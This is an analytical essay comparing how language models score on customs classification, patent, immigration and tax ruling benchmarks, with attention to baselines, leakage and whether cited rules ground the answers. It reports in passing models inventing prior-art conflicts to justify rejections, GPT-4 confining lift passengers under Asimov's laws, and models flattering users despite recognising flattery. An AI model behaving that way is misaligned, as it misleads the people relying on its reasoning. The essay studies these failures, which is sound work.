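|---|---:|---:|---:|
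| ATLAS model (trained Llama 3.3) | 57.5% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 13.5% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.3 before training | 20.7% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.0% | 1.5% | 18.8% |

Out of 200 products, the ATLAS model got 30 more right than GPT-5 at ten digits but only four more at six digits. Only the smaller gap could easily be chance. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Yuvraj and Devarakonda suggest that large commercial models have already learned a good deal about the international categories, so training on CROSS helps mainly with the US subheadings. The last column supports this, although the ATLAS model may also have benefited from the wording of the questions and from similar rulings in its training set.

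Two rows need correcting or explaining because their percentages imply about 140 questions rather than 200. The researchers report three correct codes for the untrained Llama as 2.1 percent and 29 as 20.7 percent. Out of 200, the figures would be 1.5 and 14.5 percent.

Gemini probably gave no readable code for many products, which may explain most of its low score. Its answers matched the official codes for an average of 2.92 leading digits, and most of that average came from the 62 answers that were correct to six digits. The other 138 matched for less than one digit on average, while GPT-5's wrong codes matched for nearly three. Even a model with little knowledge of the tariff usually gets the two-digit chapter right. On HSCodeComp, which has expert labels, Gemini came within a point of GPT-5 at six digits.

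The researchers give no majority baseline, but it must be low. Machinery is the largest chapter they list, with 19 percent of the rulings, and those are spread over 801 codes. A bigger uncertainty is how they chose the 200 test rulings. They first described the sample as random, but in the 2026 version they described it as stratified across varied chapters such as machinery and electrical goods. If the second description is right, the scores don't apply to CROSS as a whole.

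### What tools added

In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on HSCodeComp's 632 marketplace products, first alone and then inside SmolAgents, an open-source framework that let it search the web. GPT-5 could see the product's picture in both tests. The two columns on the right show how often GPT-5 got each pair of digits right when it had all the earlier digits right.

| Digits | Correct so far, alone | Correct so far, with tools | This step, alone | This step, with tools |
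|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First 2 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82% | 82% |
| First 4 | 70.9% | 72.1% | 86% | 88% |
| First 6 | 60.0% | 62.4% | 85% | 87% |
| First 8 | 41.5% | 52.4% | 69% | 84% |
| All 10 | 29.3% | 46.8% | 71% | 89% |

Tools raised GPT-5's ten-digit score by 17.6 percentage points (nearly 14 without pictures). If tools had improved only the first six digits, the score would have risen by just over one point, so more than 16 of the 17.6 points came from the last four digits, which are national.

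This is probably because models can easily look up the national digits but have trouble remembering them. A model can learn from any country's text that textile articles without their own heading go in 6307.90, but codes such as 6307.90.98 exist only in the US tariff, which changes more often. Yang and colleagues also found that models without tools often gave codes that were out of date or had never existed. With tools, most wrong answers were real, current codes for other goods.

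The tools barely helped with choosing among headings, the step where the chapter notes and interpretive rules matter most. With the tools, GPT-5 still assigned the wrong six-digit code to almost 38 percent of the products. Some of these apparent errors are probably faults in the expert labels, but the labels were the same with and without tools, so they don't explain why the improvement was so small.

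Yang and colleagues gave the systems the written decision rules that their human experts had used. Accuracy at ten digits fell from 46.8 to 43.8 percent for SmolAgents, rose from 41.3 to 43.0 percent for a second framework and didn't change for a third. Having the model answer up to 16 times and take a vote made almost no difference, and asking it to review its own work lowered the score slightly. The model seems to have made the same mistakes repeatedly, since voting should have removed many of the random ones.

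In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 64.2 percent accuracy at six digits on the same products. Their system has Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus follow six fixed steps, from listing the product's features to comparing headings against the chapter notes. It beat GPT-5 with tools by 1.8 points, or about 12 products, which could be chance. The team didn't attempt the last four digits, because their system uses the Chinese tariff.

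The system chose the wrong four-digit heading for 158 products. In 35 of these cases, its search never found the labelled heading. In 102, it found the heading, read the relevant notes and kept it on the shortlist, but ranked another heading above it. The labelled heading was among the system's top three for 91.5 percent of all the products. The system could therefore be more useful than its first-choice score suggests to a customs broker who wants a shortlist to check, but not to an importer who files the first answer without checking it.

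### Developers who test their own products

Yuvraj and Devarakonda work for Flexify.AI, which runs a tariff website, and their own model came first in their test. But they published the model and the questions, so a competitor can repeat the comparison.

Judy's 2024 comparison of four classification services also put the author's own company first. The table shows how many of the 103 products from CROSS each service classified correctly.

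| Service | Correct chapter | Correct full code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tarifflo (Judy's company) | 99 | 91 |
| Avalara, manual service | 100 | 82 |
| Zonos | 93 | 45 |
| World Customs Organization's BACUDA | 57 | 13 (six digits only) |

Judy gives Tarifflo's accuracy as 89.2 percent, which is 91 out of 102 products, but 91 out of 103 is 88.3 percent. With either total, Tarifflo leads Avalara by nine products, which could be chance in such a small sample. As with GPT-5 and the ATLAS model, the difference arose in the later digits of the code. Avalara chose the right chapter for one more product than Tarifflo did.

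Because licensed professionals do Avalara's work, with help from AI, its 82 correct codes are the closest thing in these customs tests to a measure of how often an outside specialist agrees with CBP. Avalara's process takes days or weeks, while Tarifflo took about 30 seconds per product.

Tarifflo's tool supports its answers with the tariff, the explanatory notes and "relevant court rulings". Judy also uses "court ruling" for the CBP letters in CROSS, so the tool may have had access to the archive that supplied the questions. Judy doesn't mention blocking the tool's access to the 100 test rulings. According to Yang and colleagues, the data are not public, so nobody outside the company can check.

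The HSCodeComp researchers also had a possible conflict of interest, since they work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. But their results did not favor those models. Qwen-Max got 3.8 percent of the ten-digit codes right on its own and 17.4 percent with SmolAgents, far behind GPT-5 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues ran only their own system and took the competing scores from earlier papers, so they could not have set up a competing system to do poorly. They could have adjusted their own system while looking at the test, though, and their results come from its seventh version.

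### Predicting patent appeals

For PILOT-Bench, Jang and colleagues tested nine models on both sides' arguments in 15,482 patent appeals. The strongest were commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

When asked to name the sections of patent law in dispute, OpenAI's o3 gave exactly the right set in 59.6 percent of appeals. It usually erred by naming too many sections. It found 86 percent of the sections on the official lists, but about a quarter of the sections it named weren't on them.

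Scores for predicting which procedural regulations the board would cite depended heavily on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 49.5 percent when the prompt presented the two sides' arguments separately and 77.6 percent when it merged them into one text. GPT-4o scored 63.1 percent with separate arguments, but 0.4 percent when the prompt also included the patent's claims. Adding the claims could not have removed GPT-4o's knowledge of the regulations, so this task is a poor measure of legal knowledge.

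The task most relevant to using ruling archives as ground truth is predicting which of six possible outcomes the board chose. When the two sides' arguments were presented separately, o3 was again the most accurate, at 58.6 percent. Judging that score requires the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome.

Solar Pro 2, a weak model from the Korean company Upstage, was right on 53.9 percent of the appeals. But when its accuracy is calculated separately for each of the six outcomes, the average is 16.2 percent. A program that always gave the same answer would average 16.7 percent. Solar Pro 2 therefore seems to have given the most common answer, "affirmed", nearly every time, which suggests that the baseline accuracy from always answering "affirmed" is about 54 percent.

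On that estimate, o3 beat the baseline by less than 5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, at 50.6 and 50.5 percent, did worse than a program that affirms everything. Gemini was better than o3 at recognising the rarer outcomes, though, with a macro-F1 score of 24 against 21. An applicant deciding whether to appeal might therefore prefer Gemini, since a tool that nearly always predicts defeat doesn't help with that decision.

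### Allowing and rejecting patent applications

For *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the complete examination records of 480 recent patents, which include 1,075 office actions. A model receives the claims as they stood at the time and, after the first round, the applicant's latest reply. It then writes the examiner's next office action, including the decision to allow or reject the application.

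Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest decision accuracy, at 52.8 percent, followed by GPT-5-mini at 52.7 percent. Both are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' models. A system that allowed every application would score 44.6 percent, the share of office actions that were allowances.

A slightly more complex program could probably beat every model. Examiners reject most applications at first, and all 480 applications seem to have succeeded eventually. The program would predict a rejection if the applicant had not replied and an allowance if the applicant had. If 80 percent of the first office actions were ordinary rejections, it would be right about 71 percent of the time without using the description of the invention.

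The models mostly erred by rejecting applications that the examiner had allowed. Wang and colleagues found that the models often made up conflicts with earlier inventions to justify these rejections. Giving the models the documents that the real examiner and applicant had cited didn't reliably help. With these documents, Gemini's decision accuracy fell from 50.0 to 46.4 percent, although it became better at citing the right sections of law.

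Wang and colleagues also had another model grade the writing from 1 to 10. When GPT-5-mini had the cited documents, its office actions scored 7.8 for style but 3.1 for soundness. Its replies on behalf of applicants scored 8.7 for soundness. A reply answers objections that an examiner has already found and spelled out.

Other tests break the examiner's work into smaller parts. Wang and colleagues describe PANORAMA, in which a model identifies the relevant earlier inventions and the grounds for rejection, and PEDANTIC, which covers only whether a claim's wording is definite enough. Testing these parts separately makes it easier to see which step went wrong than testing only a single verdict on the whole application.

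Ikoma and Mitamura (2025), in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, tested one of these steps. They gave models a patent claim and the passages from an earlier document that an examiner had cited against the application. Half of the 398 test patents were represented by the original claim, which the examiner had rejected as not new, and the other half by the amended claim, which the examiner later accepted. Llama 3 70B scored highest, at 62.4 percent. Always giving the same answer would score about 50 percent.

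The models did better without the earlier document. GPT-4o reached 72.9 percent when it saw only the claim, even though judging whether an invention is new requires comparing it with something earlier. Claim length probably explains this. Applicants amend a claim by adding detail, and in the unfiltered training data accepted claims averaged 216 words and rejected ones 112. Ikoma and Mitamura corrected for this difference in the training data but not in the test data. If the test claims vary in length as the unfiltered training claims did, a program that called every claim longer than about 145 words "novel" would be right roughly three-quarters of the time.

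When the models did have the earlier document, they tended to overlook similarities. Llama 3 70B recognised only a third of the claims that weren't new, but when it called a claim "not novel", it was right 81 percent of the time. In one case it missed that a "speculative instruction prefix" in the earlier document was an example of the broader kind of instruction in the claim. One of the two researchers answered 12 of 20 questions correctly, but that is too small a sample to serve as a human benchmark. The Japan Patent Office, which could use such a tool, sponsored the study but had no evident stake in which model performed best.

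### Immigration appeals and tax

Dou and colleagues tested eight models on 28 AAO cases chosen for their difficulty. GPT-5.1 did best, with a macro-F1 score of 71.5. The 95 percent interval runs from 55 to 88, so its true performance could be anywhere from barely better than chance to much better.

Half of the 28 appeals succeeded, so always answering "dismissed" would give a macro-F1 of 33 and guessing at random would give about 50. GPT-5.1's score is the highest of 24, because the researchers tried each model with three kinds of prompt, and this makes its lead over guessing less convincing than it looks. If all 24 combinations of model and prompt had been guessing independently, with the same margin of error, the best score would still have been about 67 on average.

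The newer GPT-5.2 scored 58.3 with the same kind of prompt, but the intervals overlap so much that this isn't evidence of a decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 when it answered directly and 63 when it wrote a small program to work out the answer. Dou and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. Since random guesses would score far above 7.2, most of Claude's direct answers were probably in the wrong format.

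None of this shows how well a model would do on ordinary appeals, many of which may be easier to decide.

The same researchers included tax questions, but took them from SARA. On the 35 hardest calculations, o3 scored highest, at 44.4 percent. On 30 hard yes-or-no questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest macro-F1, 70.0. High marks on SARA wouldn't show that a model can predict letter rulings, because the facts in a SARA problem take up a few sentences, while a letter ruling may apply several provisions to a corporate reorganisation described over many pages.

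A test built on letter rulings would need many adverse letters, which are rare in the archive. It could start with the 473 that Marks identified. Pairing them with 473 favourable letters from the same years and on similar subjects would give a test with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points and a baseline of 50 percent. Many of the letters are decades old, so the test builder would also have to supply the tax law of the time.

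### Which scores can be compared

Two scores are comparable when the systems answered the same questions, from the same information, under the same marking. GPT-5's HSCodeComp scores with and without tools meet that standard except for the tools, which the experiment was designed to test. Even when the conditions match, a small sample can make a comparison unreliable. Yang and colleagues manually tested three commercial research agents on 49 products, and the best of them, Gemini Deep Research, scored 2 percentage points below SmolAgents with GPT-5, a difference of one product.

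Tarifflo's 88 percent and the ATLAS model's 40 percent are both for ten-digit codes from CROSS, but the products were different. Judy's descriptions included every detail that a language model had picked out as relevant to classification, and Tarifflo's tool may have had access to past rulings. The 48-point gap could come largely from these differences. The 64.2 percent that Zhang and colleagues reported is for six-digit codes and the 46.8 percent from SmolAgents is for ten-digit codes, so the higher figure isn't an advance on the lower one.

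Patent and customs scores are further apart still. Someone guessing at random has almost no chance of hitting a ten-digit code but a good chance of guessing a patent decision. One adjustment is to ask how many of the baseline's errors a model avoided:

(score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

| Patent test | Baseline | Best score | Baseline errors avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PILOT-Bench, six outcomes | about 54% | 58.6% | 10% |
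| PatRe, type of office action | 44.6% | 52.8% | 15% |
| Novelty, with the earlier document | 50% | 62.4% | 25% |

This removes the advantage of a skewed archive, but it doesn't show that novelty is the easiest of the three tasks. Each test used different models, the length of the claim gave a clue to the answer in the novelty questions, and the PILOT-Bench appeals were cases that someone had thought worth contesting. DeonticBench isn't in the table because its macro-F1 score isn't a share of correct answers.

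Comparisons with people are weaker evidence than they appear. Yang and colleagues reported that human experts scored 95.0 percent on HSCodeComp, but experts of the same kind wrote the labels, so the figure measures how well specialists agree with one another. The professionals in Judy's study agreed with CBP itself on only about 80 percent of products. No one gave any of these tests to a second CBP specialist, patent judge or AAO officer. Even if two CBP specialists would agree on only 80 percent of the ATLAS products, GPT-5's 25 percent would still be far too low. But o3's 58.6 percent on patent appeals is harder to judge, because nobody knows how often a second panel of judges would have reached the same decision.

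## What matching the rulings shows about judgment

A test that compares only codes would give full marks to a customs broker, a new CBP specialist and a senior one who all classify the electric foot warmers under 6307.90.98, even if their reasons differ. The broker might remember that CBP tends to treat heated textile goods as textiles. The new specialist might find the note that excludes heated articles worn on the person and apply it without further thought. The senior specialist might notice that the note doesn't settle whether a pocket for the feet is "worn", and work out which answer fits the note better.

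*Prediction* is anticipating what officials will decide, by any method that works. *Rule application* is reaching the answer the stated rules require for the facts. *Judgment* is choosing an answer for good reasons when the rules allow more than one. A model may be good at one of these and poor at the others, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one it is good at.

### Core and penumbra

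In the 1958 essay *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart explained the difference between applying a rule and exercising judgment. In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. A car falls within the *core* of the word "vehicle", where its meaning is settled. Roller skates and toy cars fall in the *penumbra*, where people who know the language well can disagree. Note 1(a) to Chapter 85 of the tariff names electrically warmed blankets, so they are in the core, while the foot warmers are in the penumbra of "worn on or about the person". University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appellate judge asking an AI model a similar question, whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

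A rule's wording alone doesn't always show where its core ends. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with the example of a working army truck that veterans want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but deciding whether the ban covers it requires considering the ban's purpose. A test builder who wants to separate core cases from penumbral ones therefore needs specialists to sort them.

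Sorting cases into core and penumbra matters because very different models can get the same score. Suppose 80 of 100 customs cases are in the core, and the 20 in the penumbra each have two plausible codes. A model that applies clear rules perfectly and picks at random between the two codes in the penumbra matches about 90 rulings. Another model, which has learned CBP's habits from old rulings without using the tariff, also matches 90, with 73 in the core and 17 in the penumbra. An importer with a doubtful product should prefer the second model, and an agency that has just changed its tariff should prefer the first.

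Dou and colleagues tested models on both clear rules and rules that call for judgment. They gave OpenAI's o3 the rules and some worked examples, and had it write a program to compute each answer. On the hard airline baggage fees, where the rules nearly always give a clear answer, it got 90.8 percent right. On the hard immigration appeals, where the AAO often has to weigh evidence, the same method had a macro-F1 of 49.4, about what guessing would achieve. These two scores don't establish that o3 applies rules well but judges poorly, because a long chain of clear rules can also produce a low score. With the same method, o3 got only 15.2 percent of the hard tax calculations right, and the tax rules in that test also have a single correct answer.

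### Whether prediction is enough

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. thought prediction was the main business of lawyers. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He suggested looking at the law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for the rules themselves but wants to know what will happen if he breaks them.

Holmes's view makes a strong case for using ruling archives as they are. An importer has to pay the duty CBP demands, and customs brokers already sell forecasts of it. In the penumbra, where the rules leave the choice to an official, a forecast may be all there is to get right. A model that kept matching CBP for years, on new kinds of product and through several revisions of the tariff, could hardly do so without somehow taking the rules into account, and it would be hard to name anything important that it lacked.

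Hart replied that this describes the law only from the outside. A CBP specialist can't classify a sample by predicting what CBP will decide, because the specialist is making that decision for CBP. The specialist needs a reason to choose one code over another and looks for it in the tariff. If CBP used a model trained to predict its rulings to issue them instead, the model would be predicting decisions that nobody makes any more.

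A model that predicts rulings well also learns habits of the decision-makers that no rule supports. A 2019 study of five patent offices found that examiners favoured local applicants, so a model that matched their decisions perfectly would do the same.

Some of these objections wouldn't apply to the imagined model that keeps matching rulings through every revision of the rules. But testing a model on a few hundred past rulings under one version of the rules can't show that it would do this. Predicting rulings is therefore enough for an importer budgeting for duty, but not for an agency that wants to make or check decisions.

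### From matching rulings to following rules

Concluding from a high score that a model follows the rules is an inference to the best explanation. Officials reach their rulings by following the tariff, so a model that matches those rulings far more often than chance probably follows it too. Memory, leaked answers and resemblance to earlier rulings could also explain the score. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to examine how the model behaves when given the rules.

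GPT-5 did little or no better on HSCodeComp when given the human experts' written method. Yang and colleagues conclude that current systems struggle to apply human-written decision rules.

The page of written advice didn't help GPT-5, but the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 was ignoring the rules or already using them. The largest change, a fall from 46.8 to 43.8 percent in one agent framework, is 19 products out of 632, which could be chance. The advice was mostly a paraphrase of the six General Interpretive Rules, which GPT-5 very probably knew already, and it included none of the chapter notes that settle many hard cases. One paraphrase is also wrong. It assigns a plastic cup with a metal base to plastics because plastic is the original material, whereas under the official Rule 2(b), goods of mixed materials are classified according to Rule 3.

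In another experiment, they varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before using its search tools in one framework, WebSailor. Accuracy was 40.8 percent when it searched straight away, 37.3 percent with moderate reasoning and 35.4 percent with the most. In the cases they examined, GPT-5 had often worked out a full code before searching, and its mistakes made the searches less useful. On this test, looking things up seems to have contributed more to the score than reasoning from the rules did.

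In 102 of the 158 heading errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, their system had found the labelled heading but ranked another above it. This suggests that it could find the right rules but not choose them over others.

By the verdicts of their label audit, however, at least 68 of the 102 "errors" were correct answers, open questions or products with faulty data. The audit covered 226 disagreements, including all 102 of these cases, because a wrong heading also makes the six-digit code wrong. The auditors thought the label had better support in only 34 of the 226.

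The 34 clear mistakes are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues found five recurring patterns among them, three of which concern priority between rules. The system sometimes classified a plastic product by its material instead of its form, put a machine part in a general parts chapter instead of with its machine, or chose a leftover heading over a specific one. In these cases the system failed to apply the rules correctly, since the tariff states which consideration comes first.

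The patent study by Wang and colleagues reports cruder failures. When the models had the documents the real examiner had cited, they could pick out relevant ones but often failed to compare them carefully with the claim, treating a superficial similarity as a match. In one published example, about a system for developing video games, the model rejected all 30 claims and then declared two of them ready for allowance. In another, where the model had no earlier documents, it noted that the applicant had cancelled claims 1 to 12 and then rejected claims 1 to 10 in the same words as in its first decision.

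These examples don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers selected them. But Wang and colleagues also had three PhD students in intellectual property rate 100 generated office actions without knowing which model had written each one. The models' average scores out of 10 ranged from 1.6 to 2.7 for soundness and from 4.6 to 6.6 for style. Matching the examiner's decision had a correlation of 0.49 with the students' ratings, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in them and is a poor substitute for having someone read the model's reasons.

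### Right answers with the wrong rule

*Groundedness* is whether the rule a system cites supports the answer it gives. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) measured it in legal research tools, which search legal documents and use a language model to write an answer from the results. The researchers marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then called a correct answer *grounded* if it cited sources that supported its main statements, *misgrounded* if it cited sources that didn't, and *ungrounded* if it cited none.

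Magesh and colleagues give the example of the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that recognised the right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They counted misgrounded answers as hallucinations, along with incorrect ones, because a lawyer who trusts the citation will be misled.

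Lexis+ AI gave answers that were both correct and grounded to 65 percent of just over 200 questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for 42 percent. The specialised tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, although their makers had advertised them as avoiding the problem. These were 2024 products, so their error rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the distinction between a correct answer and a grounded one is still useful.

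In a customs test, a model might correctly classify the foot warmers under heading 6307 but cite Rule 3(c), which selects the last heading in numerical order. That rule would put them under 8516. A test that graded only the code would still mark the answer correct.

A model can also cite the right law and still reach the wrong decision. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote office actions with the examiner's documents, 54.7 percent of the sections of patent law it cited were ones the examiner had used. But it chose the right type of decision only 9.7 percent of the time, partly because it often called a rejection final when it wasn't.

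Checking citations can also give a marker reason to question the official answer, which comparing the codes alone would not. One HSCodeComp product is a silicone bracelet that identifies the wearer to medical staff as having type 2 diabetes. GPT-5 classified it as imitation jewellery, citing CBP rulings on silicone wristbands and a medical identity bracelet. The experts had labelled it as an article of plastics. Yang and colleagues say GPT-5 applied the rules wrongly, because the bracelet's medical function outweighs its form. But if the rulings are as GPT-5 described them, CBP's practice supports GPT-5's classification.

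A citation can support an answer even if it played no part in producing it. A model may produce the code from memory and then find a note that fits. Zhang and colleagues' system prints the text of the notes it relies on, so a customs officer can check whether they support the code. But the officer can't tell from the printed notes whether different notes would have changed the system's answer.

### Five tests on a spool of filament

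To find that out, a researcher has to change the question and see what happens to the answer. CBP's *The tariff classification of 3D printing filaments from China* (2018) is a good starting point. It covers filaments of two plastics, ABS and polylactic acid (PLA), in thicknesses of 1.75 and 3 millimetres, on spools that fit a 3D printer. CBP classified them all under 3916.90.30.

The result depends on form and thickness. Heading 39.07 covers PLA only in primary forms such as granules and powders. Heading 39.16 covers plastic monofilament more than 1 millimetre thick. Thinner synthetic monofilament generally belongs with textiles in heading 54.04. CBP applied this limit in *The tariff classification of monofilament racket strings from Taiwan* (2025), classifying a string 1.29 millimetres thick in heading 39.16 because it was too thick for 54.04.

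The table shows an ordinary question about the PLA filament and five variations of it. The model receives the text of the competing headings and the relevant notes, except where the rules are removed.

| Test | What changes | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Nothing: the filament is 1.75 mm thick | 3916.90 |
| Remove the rule text | No tariff text, and an instruction to use only the text supplied | The text supplied doesn't settle the code |
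| Alter the rule | The limit becomes 2 mm wherever it appears | Heading 54.04 for 1.75 mm filament, still 3916.90 for 3 mm |
| Change one decisive fact | The filament is 0.8 mm thick | Heading 54.04 |
| Require the operative clause | The model must quote the words that decide the case | "any cross-sectional dimension exceeds 1 mm" |
| Ask for confidence on a disputed case | The maker has set the filament into permanent coils | A probability for 3916.90 and another for 3926.90 |

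If the model still answers 3916.90 without the tariff text, the answer came from its training. That isn't necessarily a fault, since human specialists also remember the tariff. The researcher should therefore also drop the instruction, test many products, and measure how much accuracy falls when the text is missing. A small fall would mean the supplied rules added little, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned the rules or only the rulings.

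Altering the rule shows whether the model uses the text it has been given. If it answers from memory, whether of CBP's ruling or of the real limit, it will still give 3916.90 for the 1.75-millimetre filament. No official has ever applied the altered rule, so, unlike with pairs of real old and new rules, there is no ruling to check the answer against. The filament example can be checked without one, because 1.75 millimetres is below the altered limit of 2. But if the researcher changed "worn on or about the person" to "designed for wear", nobody could say with confidence how CBP would classify the foot warmers. Altered rules can therefore test application in the core, but researchers can't get correct answers from them for cases in the penumbra.

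A test that changes a fact also needs a control, or a model could score well by changing its answer every time. In the 2018 ruling, replacing PLA with ABS, or 1.75 millimetres with 3, should leave the code unchanged, so either substitution can serve as the control. A model that relies on the phrase "3D printing filament" will pass the control but fail on the 0.8-millimetre version. A researcher could also change the form of the plastic. CBP's *The tariff classification of polyether ether ketone pellets, plates, rods and filament* (2025) classifies products made from a single polymer under four codes. PLA pellets would go in 3907.70, the code that Zhang and colleagues' system wrongly gave to the filament.

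A model required to quote the operative clause should cite the wording on thickness to rule out heading 54.04 and the restriction to primary forms to rule out 3907.70. An answer that gave 3916.90 because of the filament's "essential character" would be misgrounded, since the filament is a single material and Rule 3(b) therefore does not apply.

The rules may not settle how to classify the coiled filament. Heading 39.16 allows monofilament that is surface-worked "but not otherwise worked", and it isn't obvious whether coiling counts. CBP's *The tariff classification of coiled and uncoiled monofilaments from Canada* (1990) put straight PVC filament in heading 39.16 and coiled filament in 3926.90, with other plastic articles. The 2018 printer filament was wound on a spool but stayed in 39.16. A product between the two could reasonably be classified under either heading. If 20 specialists classified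 it independently and 14 chose 3916.90, the best answer would be a 70 percent probability for that code.

Models have some ability to identify their own unreliable answers. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) gave GPT-5 the rules and facts for 100 tax calculations, and it got 76 right and 24 wrong. Accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed reduced the wrong answers from 24 to 9 and the right answers from 76 to 73, leaving 18 calculations for a professional.

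But these tax questions come from SARA, which uses statutes edited to remove ambiguity. The disagreements between attempts come from mistakes in applying clear rules, not from doubts about what the rules mean. Two attempts can also make the same mistake, which may be why voting hardly helped GPT-5 on customs codes.

A well-chosen probability shows that a model recognises a disputed case or can predict well how officials split, but not that it would decide the case well. To test that, specialists would have to compare the model's reasons with those of several officials without knowing which were the model's. The specialists would sometimes disagree about which reasons were best, just as officials disagree about the outcome, so there would also be a limit to how accurate this comparison could be.

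### Judges, precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with professional judges by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that left room for judgment. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the case was based on a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and law students had also taken part in an earlier version of the experiment.

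The researchers made four versions of the case by varying how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern.

A second experiment tested the technical question of which law governed a dispute. A GPT model made no legal errors, whether the law was a precise rule or an open standard. The judges made errors under both. They followed the law somewhat more often when it was a rule, but that difference could have been due to chance.

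These results suggest that a model can follow the stated law more closely than the officials whose rulings are used to score it. If sympathy for a petitioner swayed AAO officers, a model that ignored sympathy would lose points for applying the rules more strictly than they did. A model that misunderstood the rules could get the same score.

Posner and Saran don't consider the model's strictness a clear advantage. In a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They also note that GPT decided nearly the same way as the students, and infer that it is a worse judge than the professionals.

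That inference assumes that the professionals judged well in this case. The experiment measured what influenced their decisions, but it provided no independent way to tell whether a response to sympathy was wise or biased. An archive likewise records that an official departed from the usual answer, but not whether the departure was good judgment or a mistake.

### From the tariff to an AI developer's rules

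AI developers also write rules in ordinary language for their own models' behavior. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model critiques and compares responses using written principles, and the developer uses the results in training. So a model that applies the tariff well might seem likely to follow its developer's rules well too.

One reason for doubt is that many of these rules are clear in a few cases and unclear in many. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 had to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. When told that there was a deadly virus outside, GPT-4 decided to lock two passengers in. The law didn't settle whether confinement was a harm, or how to weigh it against the risk of infection.

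He and colleagues then measured how far models agree about such rules. They adapted 56 principles from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude and asked five openly available models whether AI responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including one that requires a response to indicate "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 percent of conversations.

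This measure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because it counts a single differing answer the same as an even split. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual answer 13 percent of the time, at least one would do so in half of the conversations. But to reach 85 percent, each would have to depart from it about a third of the time, so some of the rules do leave a lot open to interpretation.

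The researchers tested 12 instructions for reducing the disagreement, modelled on the ways courts read statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the text or following the rule's broader purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or close to it when the models had none of these instructions. The number of instructions that helped varied by rule, from a few to many. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made judgments more consistent.

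Consistent readings can still be wrong, because five models can share a mistake. In the planner disputes, an appeals court decided what "diary" meant, and officials then had to use that meaning. He et al. point out that AI training lacks comparable safeguards, such as appellate review. Without a body with the authority to settle what these rules mean, a test of them has no authority labels. A developer could create some by appointing a panel to decide disputed cases and publish its reasons, which would in effect be a small ruling archive.

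Judging a case is also different from obeying a rule. A customs model only classifies someone else's product, while a model subject to its developer's rules has to follow them in its own conduct, often when a user is pressing it to do something else. It might correctly identify a reply as flattery when asked to review it, and still flatter a user who wants praise.

He and colleagues did not compare models' legal skill with their conduct, so their results can't show how closely the two are related. A direct study would measure how well each model applies altered customs rules and how often it breaks its developer's rules in realistic conversations. It would also need to measure general ability, since more capable models may do better at both without one skill leading to the other. A researcher could then train one copy of a model to apply customs rules and give another copy the same amount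 of unrelated training. If only the first copy became better at following its developer's rules, that would be good evidence that the skill carries over.
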